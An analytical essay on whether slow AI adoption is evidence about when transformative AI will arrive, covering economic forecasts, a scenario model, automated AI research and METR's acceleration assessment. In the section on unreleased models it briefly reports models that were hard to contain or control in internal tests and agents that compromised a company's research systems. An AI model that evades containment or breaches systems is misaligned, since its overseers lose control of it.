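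Narayanan and Kapoor's later work has concentrated on reliability. A paper they wrote with others proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). An unreliable agent lacks an ability, so this problem bears on when AI will gain that ability, not on how long adoption takes afterward.

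Critics can accept slow diffusion and still reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, grants that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. But it argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Adoption rates in 2026 can't settle this disagreement about how large AI's effects will eventually be.

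### Slow growth with very capable AI

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI will raise growth much even when companies use it. One reason is that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to become a larger part of the economy. In a simple example, half of all workers make goods, half provide care, and people always want the two in equal amounts. If AI makes goods workers ten times as productive but doesn't help carers, the same output needs 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original workforce. With everyone still working, total output rises by only about 82%, and 91% of workers end up in care.

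Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest performer sets the productivity of the whole group. Once AI does its part of the work very well, the people around it become the weakest performers. A smarter model then adds little, because those people can't use the extra intelligence.

In February 2025 Cowen guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, and he seems to have kept that estimate. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of a Cowen keynote in which "human bottlenecks" limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%.

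Over 30 years, that extra half-point would make the economy about 16% larger than without it. Cowen thinks the world would look very different after a few decades of such growth. But such growth falls far short of the economists' definition of transformative AI, which requires productivity to grow at three to five times its historical rate. Cowen's forecast therefore contains no transformative AI in that sense, however capable the models become. It could still contain transformative AI quite soon if the term is defined by what models can do, because Cowen writes that none of these views rest on pessimism about the models. He bases his view of the technology itself on a weighted average of what he hears, often from people who work on it.

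The economist Daron Acemoglu also expects modest growth, but his reason depends more on what AI can do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he thinks that as AI automates easy tasks, workers will move to hard ones where it contributes little. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, responds that difficulty varies by degrees, with no sharp line between easy and hard tasks. A better model could weaken the limit Acemoglu describes by doing harder tasks, but it would do much less about the limit Cowen describes, which comes from the people and institutions around the model.

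### Reading the date from revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used economic trends to estimate when AI would automate all remote work. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil's estimate starts from the wages of jobs that people can do from home, which total about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by a rough extrapolation, about $20 trillion worldwide. Erdil treats the worldwide figure as the revenue AI would earn if it did all of this work, and compares it with the roughly $100 billion that customers spent in 2024 on AI chips from Nvidia, the leading maker. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take seven to eight years.

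Erdil expected growth to slow down long before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but had doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's revenue was also no longer growing exponentially. Its annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil rejected that estimate as far too pessimistic because he expected broad automation to speed up growth eventually, and he settled on a forecast between the two.

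The range from eight years to 250 shows how little can be concluded from the revenue data alone. A commenter on Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not the work AI does. Companies may buy chips years before anyone uses them productively. Revenue from AI services would measure use better, but it would still depend on both AI's ability and its adoption. If AI could do every remote job but employers bought little of it, revenue would remain low.

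A revenue forecast therefore gives a date closer to when AI's economic effects arrive than to when its capabilities do. Yet Erdil frames the question as when transformative AI capabilities will arrive, and contrasts his estimate of 20 years with the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years. Part of that difference could be the lag between capabilities and their economic effects.

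Part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Erdil expects automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general, and expects AI that does long, varied tasks to need far more computing power than AI that answers questions. On his figures, it would take about 20 years of falling chip prices, and spending of $10 trillion a year, to buy roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. He chose that amount as a plausible point for AI's work to become more economically important than people's. A shortage of computing power would delay automation even if every employer were eager to adopt it. AI developers could prove him wrong by making their software much more efficient, and he admitted that his arguments against rapid software progress were "not very strong".

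Erdil's forecast changes again if the milestone is economic growth. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast recorded for Epoch AI in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett discussed when growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as 2055–2060, 10 to 15 years after his median for remote work. The two dates would seem contradictory if both were quoted as his "AI timeline", but they are for different milestones.

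### Separate odds for ability and diffusion

*My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander's June 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, avoids this confusion by giving separate odds for each part of the process. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
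|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | no estimate |
| From AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |

Alexander bases the ten-year median on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most. AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure he considers. He gives no 75% figure for the diffusion gap because he expects that other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

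These dates are later than those in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Alexander helped write in 2025. He now mostly defers to the newer estimates of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, and sides with its members who expect later dates. His reasons include doubts about whether AI research could keep accelerating if computing power ran short, but he does not cite adoption surveys.

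A commenter on Astral Codex Ten took the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean that knowledge-work employment should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet at three to one. Others replied that AI's capabilities differ from its actual use. One multiplied the 25% by a 25% chance that the gap between capability and use would be under three years, and got about a 6% chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030. If the two probabilities are independent, 6% is a minimum, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread within a year or two, but the true figure is still far below 25%.

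Adding the medians can also mislead, because only averages always add up exactly. Here the medians add up to 2044, while the scenario Alexander considers most likely has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Both can be consistent with his odds, because a small chance of very long delays can push the median later without changing the most likely outcome.

The table also implies that AI will often become superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading, in which case adoption statistics could look unremarkable until very late. Cotra similarly worries that AI companies will apply their systems almost exclusively to AI research, so that little AI reaches the rest of the economy until the technology is already extremely capable. On this view, low adoption is about equally likely whether transformative AI is four or 15 years away, so it does not change the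 forecast, as in the top row of the Bayesian table.

Past forecasts are another reason not to infer too much from current use. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who predicted that automation would depend on programmers' ability to plan explicitly for every contingency. Later developments overturned that prediction. A newer extrapolation also failed, largely because of the switch to generative AI. Today's customers may likewise be rejecting AI because of faults that later systems won't have. But this only weakens the case that transformative AI is far off. A forecaster who expects the necessary abilities soon needs other evidence, such as the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete.

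### Will today's lag last?

Forecasters who add a fixed lag to the date of AGI assume that companies would adopt AGI about as slowly as they adopt chatbots. Alexander doubts this because AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself, from connecting to a company's systems to training its staff. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt itself to an existing job, whereas employers had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. Competition could also speed up adoption if new companies or lightly regulated countries used AI to take business from cautious rivals.

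Narayanan and Kapoor think better models will not overcome the main barriers. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the problems this causes have become obvious. Engineers know how to build something better, but many institutions would have to agree to the change. Better models might help draft a plan, but they would not give anyone the authority to impose it.

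Both sides can be right about different parts of the delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that adoption has three successive stages, and that AGI cuts the time for technical work and reorganisation by three-quarters but can't speed up changes in the law.

| Stage | Years with today's AI | Years with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting AI to the company's systems | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reorganising work and training staff | 4 | 1 |
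| Changing laws and licences | 6 | 6 |
| **Total where the law must change** | **12** | **7.5** |
| **Total where it need not** | **6** | **1.5** |

More capable AI shortens the adoption lag by three-quarters in an unregulated office but by less than 40% in a regulated occupation. A hospital that at first takes twice as long as a marketing agency to adopt AI could later take five times as long as the agency, even though both lags would be shorter. Physical work resembles the regulated case because it depends on new machines.

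Alexander gives some probability to a gap of more than ten years, almost all of it because of regulation. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years. He expects AI to build a safety record in jobs that need no government approval, then use that record to win approval elsewhere. This is plausible for accounting or legal research, where a good record in one office is relevant to the next, but less convincing for surgery, since success in marketing would prove very little about surgical safety.

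Today's adoption could also shorten the lag between AGI's arrival and its effects. A company that has connected a model to its records and decided who checks the results may be able to switch to a much better model by changing a setting. Most firms have not done this, so an adoption rate that counts any use would overstate how much shorter the lag would be.

Current adoption figures can understate the lag between the arrival of transformative AI and its effects, because trying a chatbot takes far less time than handing over half of a company's work. They can also overstate the lag, because today's AI is weaker and needs more help from people. Nobody has observed how companies respond to an AI that can do whole jobs, so a forecaster should use a wide range for the lag and allow it to differ between occupations.

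### A model with ability and use as separate inputs

Korinek told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026) that an AI capable of amazing things will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the American economy up to 2030. The model represents ability as the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and diffusion as how often people use AI when doing those tasks. If AI can review contracts but lawyers use it for four in ten, diffusion for that task is 40%.

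To a first approximation, the effect on total factor productivity is

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × ability × diffusion × gain per use.

The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. The formula uses the natural logarithm of the gain per use, so a 57% improvement counts as 0.45. Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios for the start of 2030 but don't assign probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
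|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Annual productivity growth (1.0% without AI) | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
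| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario meets the economists' definition of transformative AI by 2030, with productivity growing about seven times as fast as it would without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge work, but productivity growth only a little more than doubles.

The scenarios raise ability and diffusion together, so seeing how much each contributes requires changing one at a time in the simple formula. If ability and gain per use matched the extreme scenario but diffusion was only the modest scenario's 20%, people would use AI for 10% of all work, and productivity would be about 4.8% higher than without AI. At the extreme scenario's 60% diffusion, it would be 14.4% higher. With the lower diffusion, AI would still affect four-fifths of knowledge work, but the productivity gain would be closer to the substantial scenario's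 3.2% than to the extreme scenario's 14.4%.

Ability and diffusion enter the model only as a product, so economic results alone can't be used to work out either one. If AI can do 30% of tasks and is used for 40% of those, it does 12% of the economy's work. The share is also 12% if AI can do 60% of tasks and is used for 20% of those. In the second case AI is much more capable and organisations are much slower to adopt it, but productivity would be the same if the gain per use were the same.

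The starting values have a related weakness. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10%, well below the Census Bureau's adoption rates, because adopters use AI for only a few tasks and only some of the time. They set ability at 14%, based on the share of work time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude. Because this measures use, tasks that AI could do but that few people give it count as zero. The figure therefore probably understates ability and makes slow adoption look like weak AI. This matters less for the 2030 results, because the researchers choose the 2030 values separately.

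The public seems to distinguish between what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. In August 2026 the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional on six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, which puts ability at 44%, between the substantial and extreme scenarios. But respondents expected people to use AI for only 40% of what it could do. Based on these answers, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Many Americans therefore expect AI to be very capable in 2030 but the economy to still be recognisable.

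The model is a limited test of the lag. It takes the paths of AI ability and diffusion as given, so it can't show whether better AI spreads faster. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

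Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Small effects so far could mean that AI will remain a modest technology or that the economy is at the start of the extreme path. Korinek and colleagues say none of the three scenarios can yet be ruled out. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's ability, diffusion and productivity gains are growing. Adoption surveys can help measure diffusion, but measuring ability will still require tests of the models.

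### The same forecasts, sorted by milestone

Many apparent disagreements shrink once each forecast goes under the milestone it describes.

| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | What will happen in the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date; progress may continue rapidly | Transformative effects over decades |
| Cowen | Roughly what people in the field expect | About half a point of extra growth a year |
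| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs, median 2034 | Half of jobs automated by the late 2030s in the most likely scenario |
| Erdil | All remote work, median about 2045, though partly an estimate of adoption | US growth above 5%, median 2055–2060 |

Cowen and Alexander could agree that AI will be able to do most office work in 2034. They would still disagree about what happens next, since Alexander expects GDP to "go vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Adoption figures from 2026 can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how institutions will respond to an AI that doesn't yet exist. Alexander and Erdil disagree partly about AI's abilities, and low adoption is relevant to that question to the extent that it reflects missing skills.

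Some writers don't make clear which milestone they mean. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern of overestimating the level of ability that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Its author reads Narayanan's comments as describing gradual progress towards something like AGI over the next few decades. If that reading is right, their "normal" future includes machines that many other people would call transformative.

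Slow adoption may delay some effects of AI more than others. Cotra points out that when AI replaces the last human worker depends on the most conservative employers, in fields such as medicine and law. She is mainly concerned with the first explosive consequence, which could come from a single company or from someone using AI illegally, without waiting for regulators or reluctant customers. A national adoption rate averages over the whole economy, so it is much better evidence about when most employers will have adopted AI than about when the first dangerous use will occur.

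## Can AI become transformative without first spreading through the economy?

An AI company can use AI to build better AI whether or not anyone else uses it. If that is enough to produce transformative AI, only a handful of companies need to adopt AI first, and the share of restaurants or hospitals using a chatbot provides almost no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

Contrary to this bypass argument, AI companies may need customers, both to pay for computing power and to give their models experience they can't get in a laboratory. If so, slow adoption would delay the technology itself as well as its effects.

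### The research loop

AI researchers think of a possible improvement, write the code, run an experiment, study the results and add what works to the next model. If a model can do much of this work, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of it. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

The loop speeds up only if AI's boost to research speed outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months, and each round makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each round needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. At that rate, any number of rounds would fit within five years. But if each round needs 1.8 times as much, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI does more of the work each time.

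The most disputed premise is that research can speed up without matching growth in computing power. Agents might write the code for a thousand experiments in a day, but there must also be enough chips to run them. The table shows how much faster progress would be if AI quadrupled the amount of research work, under two simple assumptions.

| Computing power | Extra work can partly replace computing power | Every experiment needs fixed amounts of both |
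|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 times as fast | No faster |
| Doubled | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| Quadrupled | 4 times | 4 times |

The middle column is the square root of work multiplied by computing power. It could be realistic if agents design smaller experiments or abandon bad ideas sooner.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report, calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other limits disappear. The report also says that new security rules in August cut the computing power used for experiments on the company's Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by using more computing power on other models. Since they found another use for it so quickly, computing power is probably scarce, and additional research work would have to compete for it.

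### AI companies as adopters

In the BTOS, Anthropic would count as one firm among about six million, and for years it would have answered yes when asked whether it uses AI. Yet *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's study of its workforce, reports that Anthropic employees' agents work six times as many hours as the employees do, and 19 times as many in its research organisation. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) adds that the six-to-one figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own.

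OpenAI has changed just as fast. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at $2,400.

An agent's running time is a poor measure of what it achieves. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study's comparison of engineers is more informative. The 192 who adopted agents added much more code afterwards than the 74 who did not, and the company was no more likely to delete or reverse agent-written code than human-written code. The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not start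 using agents at random times, so those with a lot of code to write may have adopted them first.

Agents also depend heavily on the people directing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. Without those waits, the same sessions could do up to five times as much work, given enough chips. For now, employees are spending more of their effort on supervision, with the share of sessions devoted to managing agents rising from 10% to 22%.

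OpenAI's best-known figure measures agents' success rather than their activity. In October 2026, agents independently completed an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better delegation may explain some of the improvement.

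Success rates for individual tasks differed widely from the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People also still made the decisions about direction. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Interviewees quoted by The Rundown AI criticised the agents' research judgement, though they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

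Neither the six-to-one ratio nor the 46% measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. The tasks that agents can't do, or the supply of chips, may limit that improvement. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by the human time it takes. Even if that work now took people no time at all, they could get through only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%, or from work that nobody would otherwise have done.

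### Has AI research sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an outside evaluator. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

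METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

There are several reasons for caution. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate than deciding what to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public and would have benefited from a story of accelerating progress. However, METR took no payment for the work and saw the redacted evidence.

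Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to automated research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with rivals, or may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained with a new method to work through a problem at length before answering.

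Benchmarks may exaggerate the gains too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should finish 80% of the time, based on their benchmark scores, with the length OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. The predicted tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts that simply extend the benchmark trend. It is a weaker objection to the claim that research has sped up, because OpenAI's records of real work also show rapid improvement.

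In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

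That extrapolation holds only if research speeds up more than improvements get harder, and one doubling of the pace isn't enough to show this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far, but a chip shortage would be hard to detect while companies were still adding chips quickly. METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and weaker still that the pace will keep doubling.

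Adoption surveys did not show any of this. The BTOS rate rose by less than eight percentage points in roughly the year when Anthropic made progress that would have taken two years at its earlier pace.

### Models that customers cannot use

Firms and workers can only report using models that developers have released to them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources say these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

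Outside tests can also miss unreleased models. METR's November capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public ones. But one unreleased model became known through its results, when an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The gap between finishing a model and releasing it adds a delay that adoption surveys can't measure. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in October, no customer can adopt it for nine months. The lag between ability and use would then look like hesitation by employers, even though much of it came from the developer's caution. If developers stopped releasing their best models, adoption could level off because public products had stopped improving, while AI's abilities continued to grow.

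Caution can also slow the research loop. After OpenAI's agents compromised its research systems in July, for two weeks the company paused one kind of training on models it meant to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back even if that hurts its own interests. Anyone who bases a forecast on automated research therefore also has to predict how fast the companies will choose to go.

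### Do AI companies need sales?

A company that keeps its best models internal gives up the revenue from selling them. That revenue helps pay for the chips needed for training runs and experiments. If too few customers buy its models, a company may have to train smaller models or run fewer experiments, and AI would then take longer to gain new abilities.

Investors can pay before customers do. They may expect large profits later, or fear missing the company that succeeds first. Anthropic raised money this way when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. But investors can't cover the gap between spending and sales forever. If a hypothetical company doubled its spending on computing power every year while its sales grew by half, investors would have to cover a larger gap each year.

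| | Computing power | Sales | Gap for investors to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $40 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Year 2 | $80 billion | $45 billion | $35 billion |
| Year 3 | $160 billion | $68 billion | $92 billion |
| Year 4 | $320 billion | $101 billion | $219 billion |

More than half of the four-year gap falls in the final year. If transformative AI is two years away, investors might well cover the whole gap. If it is ten years away, the company will need customers or much slower growth in spending. Weak sales are therefore a poor argument against very short timelines, but a better one against forecasts in which computing power must keep growing rapidly into the 2030s.

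Even then, total spending matters, not the number of customers. A few thousand software companies running agents all day could pay for more chips than millions of firms with one subscription each.

Adoption figures can also affect funding by changing investors' opinions. A misread chart like Apollo's in 2025 could in principle delay AI development by making it harder to raise money, even if the chart contained no evidence about what AI could do.

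### Does broad skill need practice in real workplaces?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people make it their target. Reed expects models that improve in isolation to keep improving at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

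The argument starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing suitable for them to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating, for example, but few complete records of negotiations that show every move and its result. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Software is the main exception, because the code programmers publish is the work itself.

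One reply is that better methods could let models learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help where there are no examples. Developers could also simulate the missing experience, but they would need some way to tell whether a model had improved. Reed says that even in software, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. And some information, such as which new service customers will prefer, doesn't exist until a product reaches its market.

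Patel, who thinks AI needs continual learning, reaches a similar conclusion. Reed quotes Patel's phrase for the result, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Patel's December 2025 essay describes how this might work: many copies of an AI do different jobs, and each brings what it has learned back to a shared model. Every copy could then benefit from what one copy learned at a hospital or a law firm, whereas a person's experience mostly stays with that person. In this account, AI becomes more capable partly because it spreads through the economy.

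Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing new. This weakens the link between the argument and national adoption rates, because on this view AI needs to reach many kinds of work but not most employers. A thousand agents in each of a thousand occupations would be only a million agents, fewer than one for every 100 American workers.

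AI developers are already buying substitutes for real workplaces. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that supplies training data and simulated tasks. For a cross-border takeover, for example, an expert might design documents, spreadsheets and success criteria, and an agent would practise the task repeatedly. AI companies buy thousands of these environments, and agents can help make them, for instance by interviewing the experts.

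Whether this is enough depends on how far a skill learned in one environment carries over to others. Reed cites one supplier's account that an engineer spends a week building an environment to fix a single weakness. At that rate, a thousand engineers could build about 50,000 a year. That might cover common office tasks if each skill transfers widely, but not if every hospital and law firm needs its own environments, as Patel's argument implies.

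AI research needs less outside help than almost any other work, because AI companies have their own code, records of past experiments and quick ways to test many ideas. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a computer can check a proof. Success in these two fields shows that AI can become extremely capable at some things with hardly any diffusion. It is much weaker evidence that the same is true of managing a factory or treating patients, where results take months and depend on other people.

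An automated researcher might still discover how to make AI learn as efficiently as a person. AI could then enter a new field with little experience and catch up quickly. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Patel found it implausible that a researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give that ability to others. Neither objection is decisive. A large collection of purchased tasks might be varied enough to show which methods work, and researchers often invent methods that do things they can't do themselves.

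In December 2025, Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's assessment.

### Which adoption figures would matter?

Each argument makes a different set of figures relevant to timelines.

| What sets the pace | Useful figures | Of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Research work that agents finish unaided; speed of model improvement; computing power for experiments | National adoption rates |
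| Money from customers | AI companies' sales; spending per customer; investors' willingness to cover losses | Numbers of occasional or free users |
| Experience from real work | Range of jobs in which agents complete tasks; amount of feedback that developers can use for training | Share of firms reporting any use |

For the first argument, the best adoption data would come from inside three or four companies. Self-reports would not be enough. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Records of completed work would be more useful, especially if the companies also published how much computing power each successful experiment needed.

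The usual surveys come closest to being relevant under the third argument, but they would need different questions. A hospital that lets an agent handle appointments from start to finish, and shares the results with the agent's developer, could provide more useful training data than a thousand offices where staff use a chatbot to polish emails. The BTOS would count the hospital and each of those offices equally. If the hospital forbade the developer to train on its records, its use of AI would help pay for the next model but provide no data to train it.
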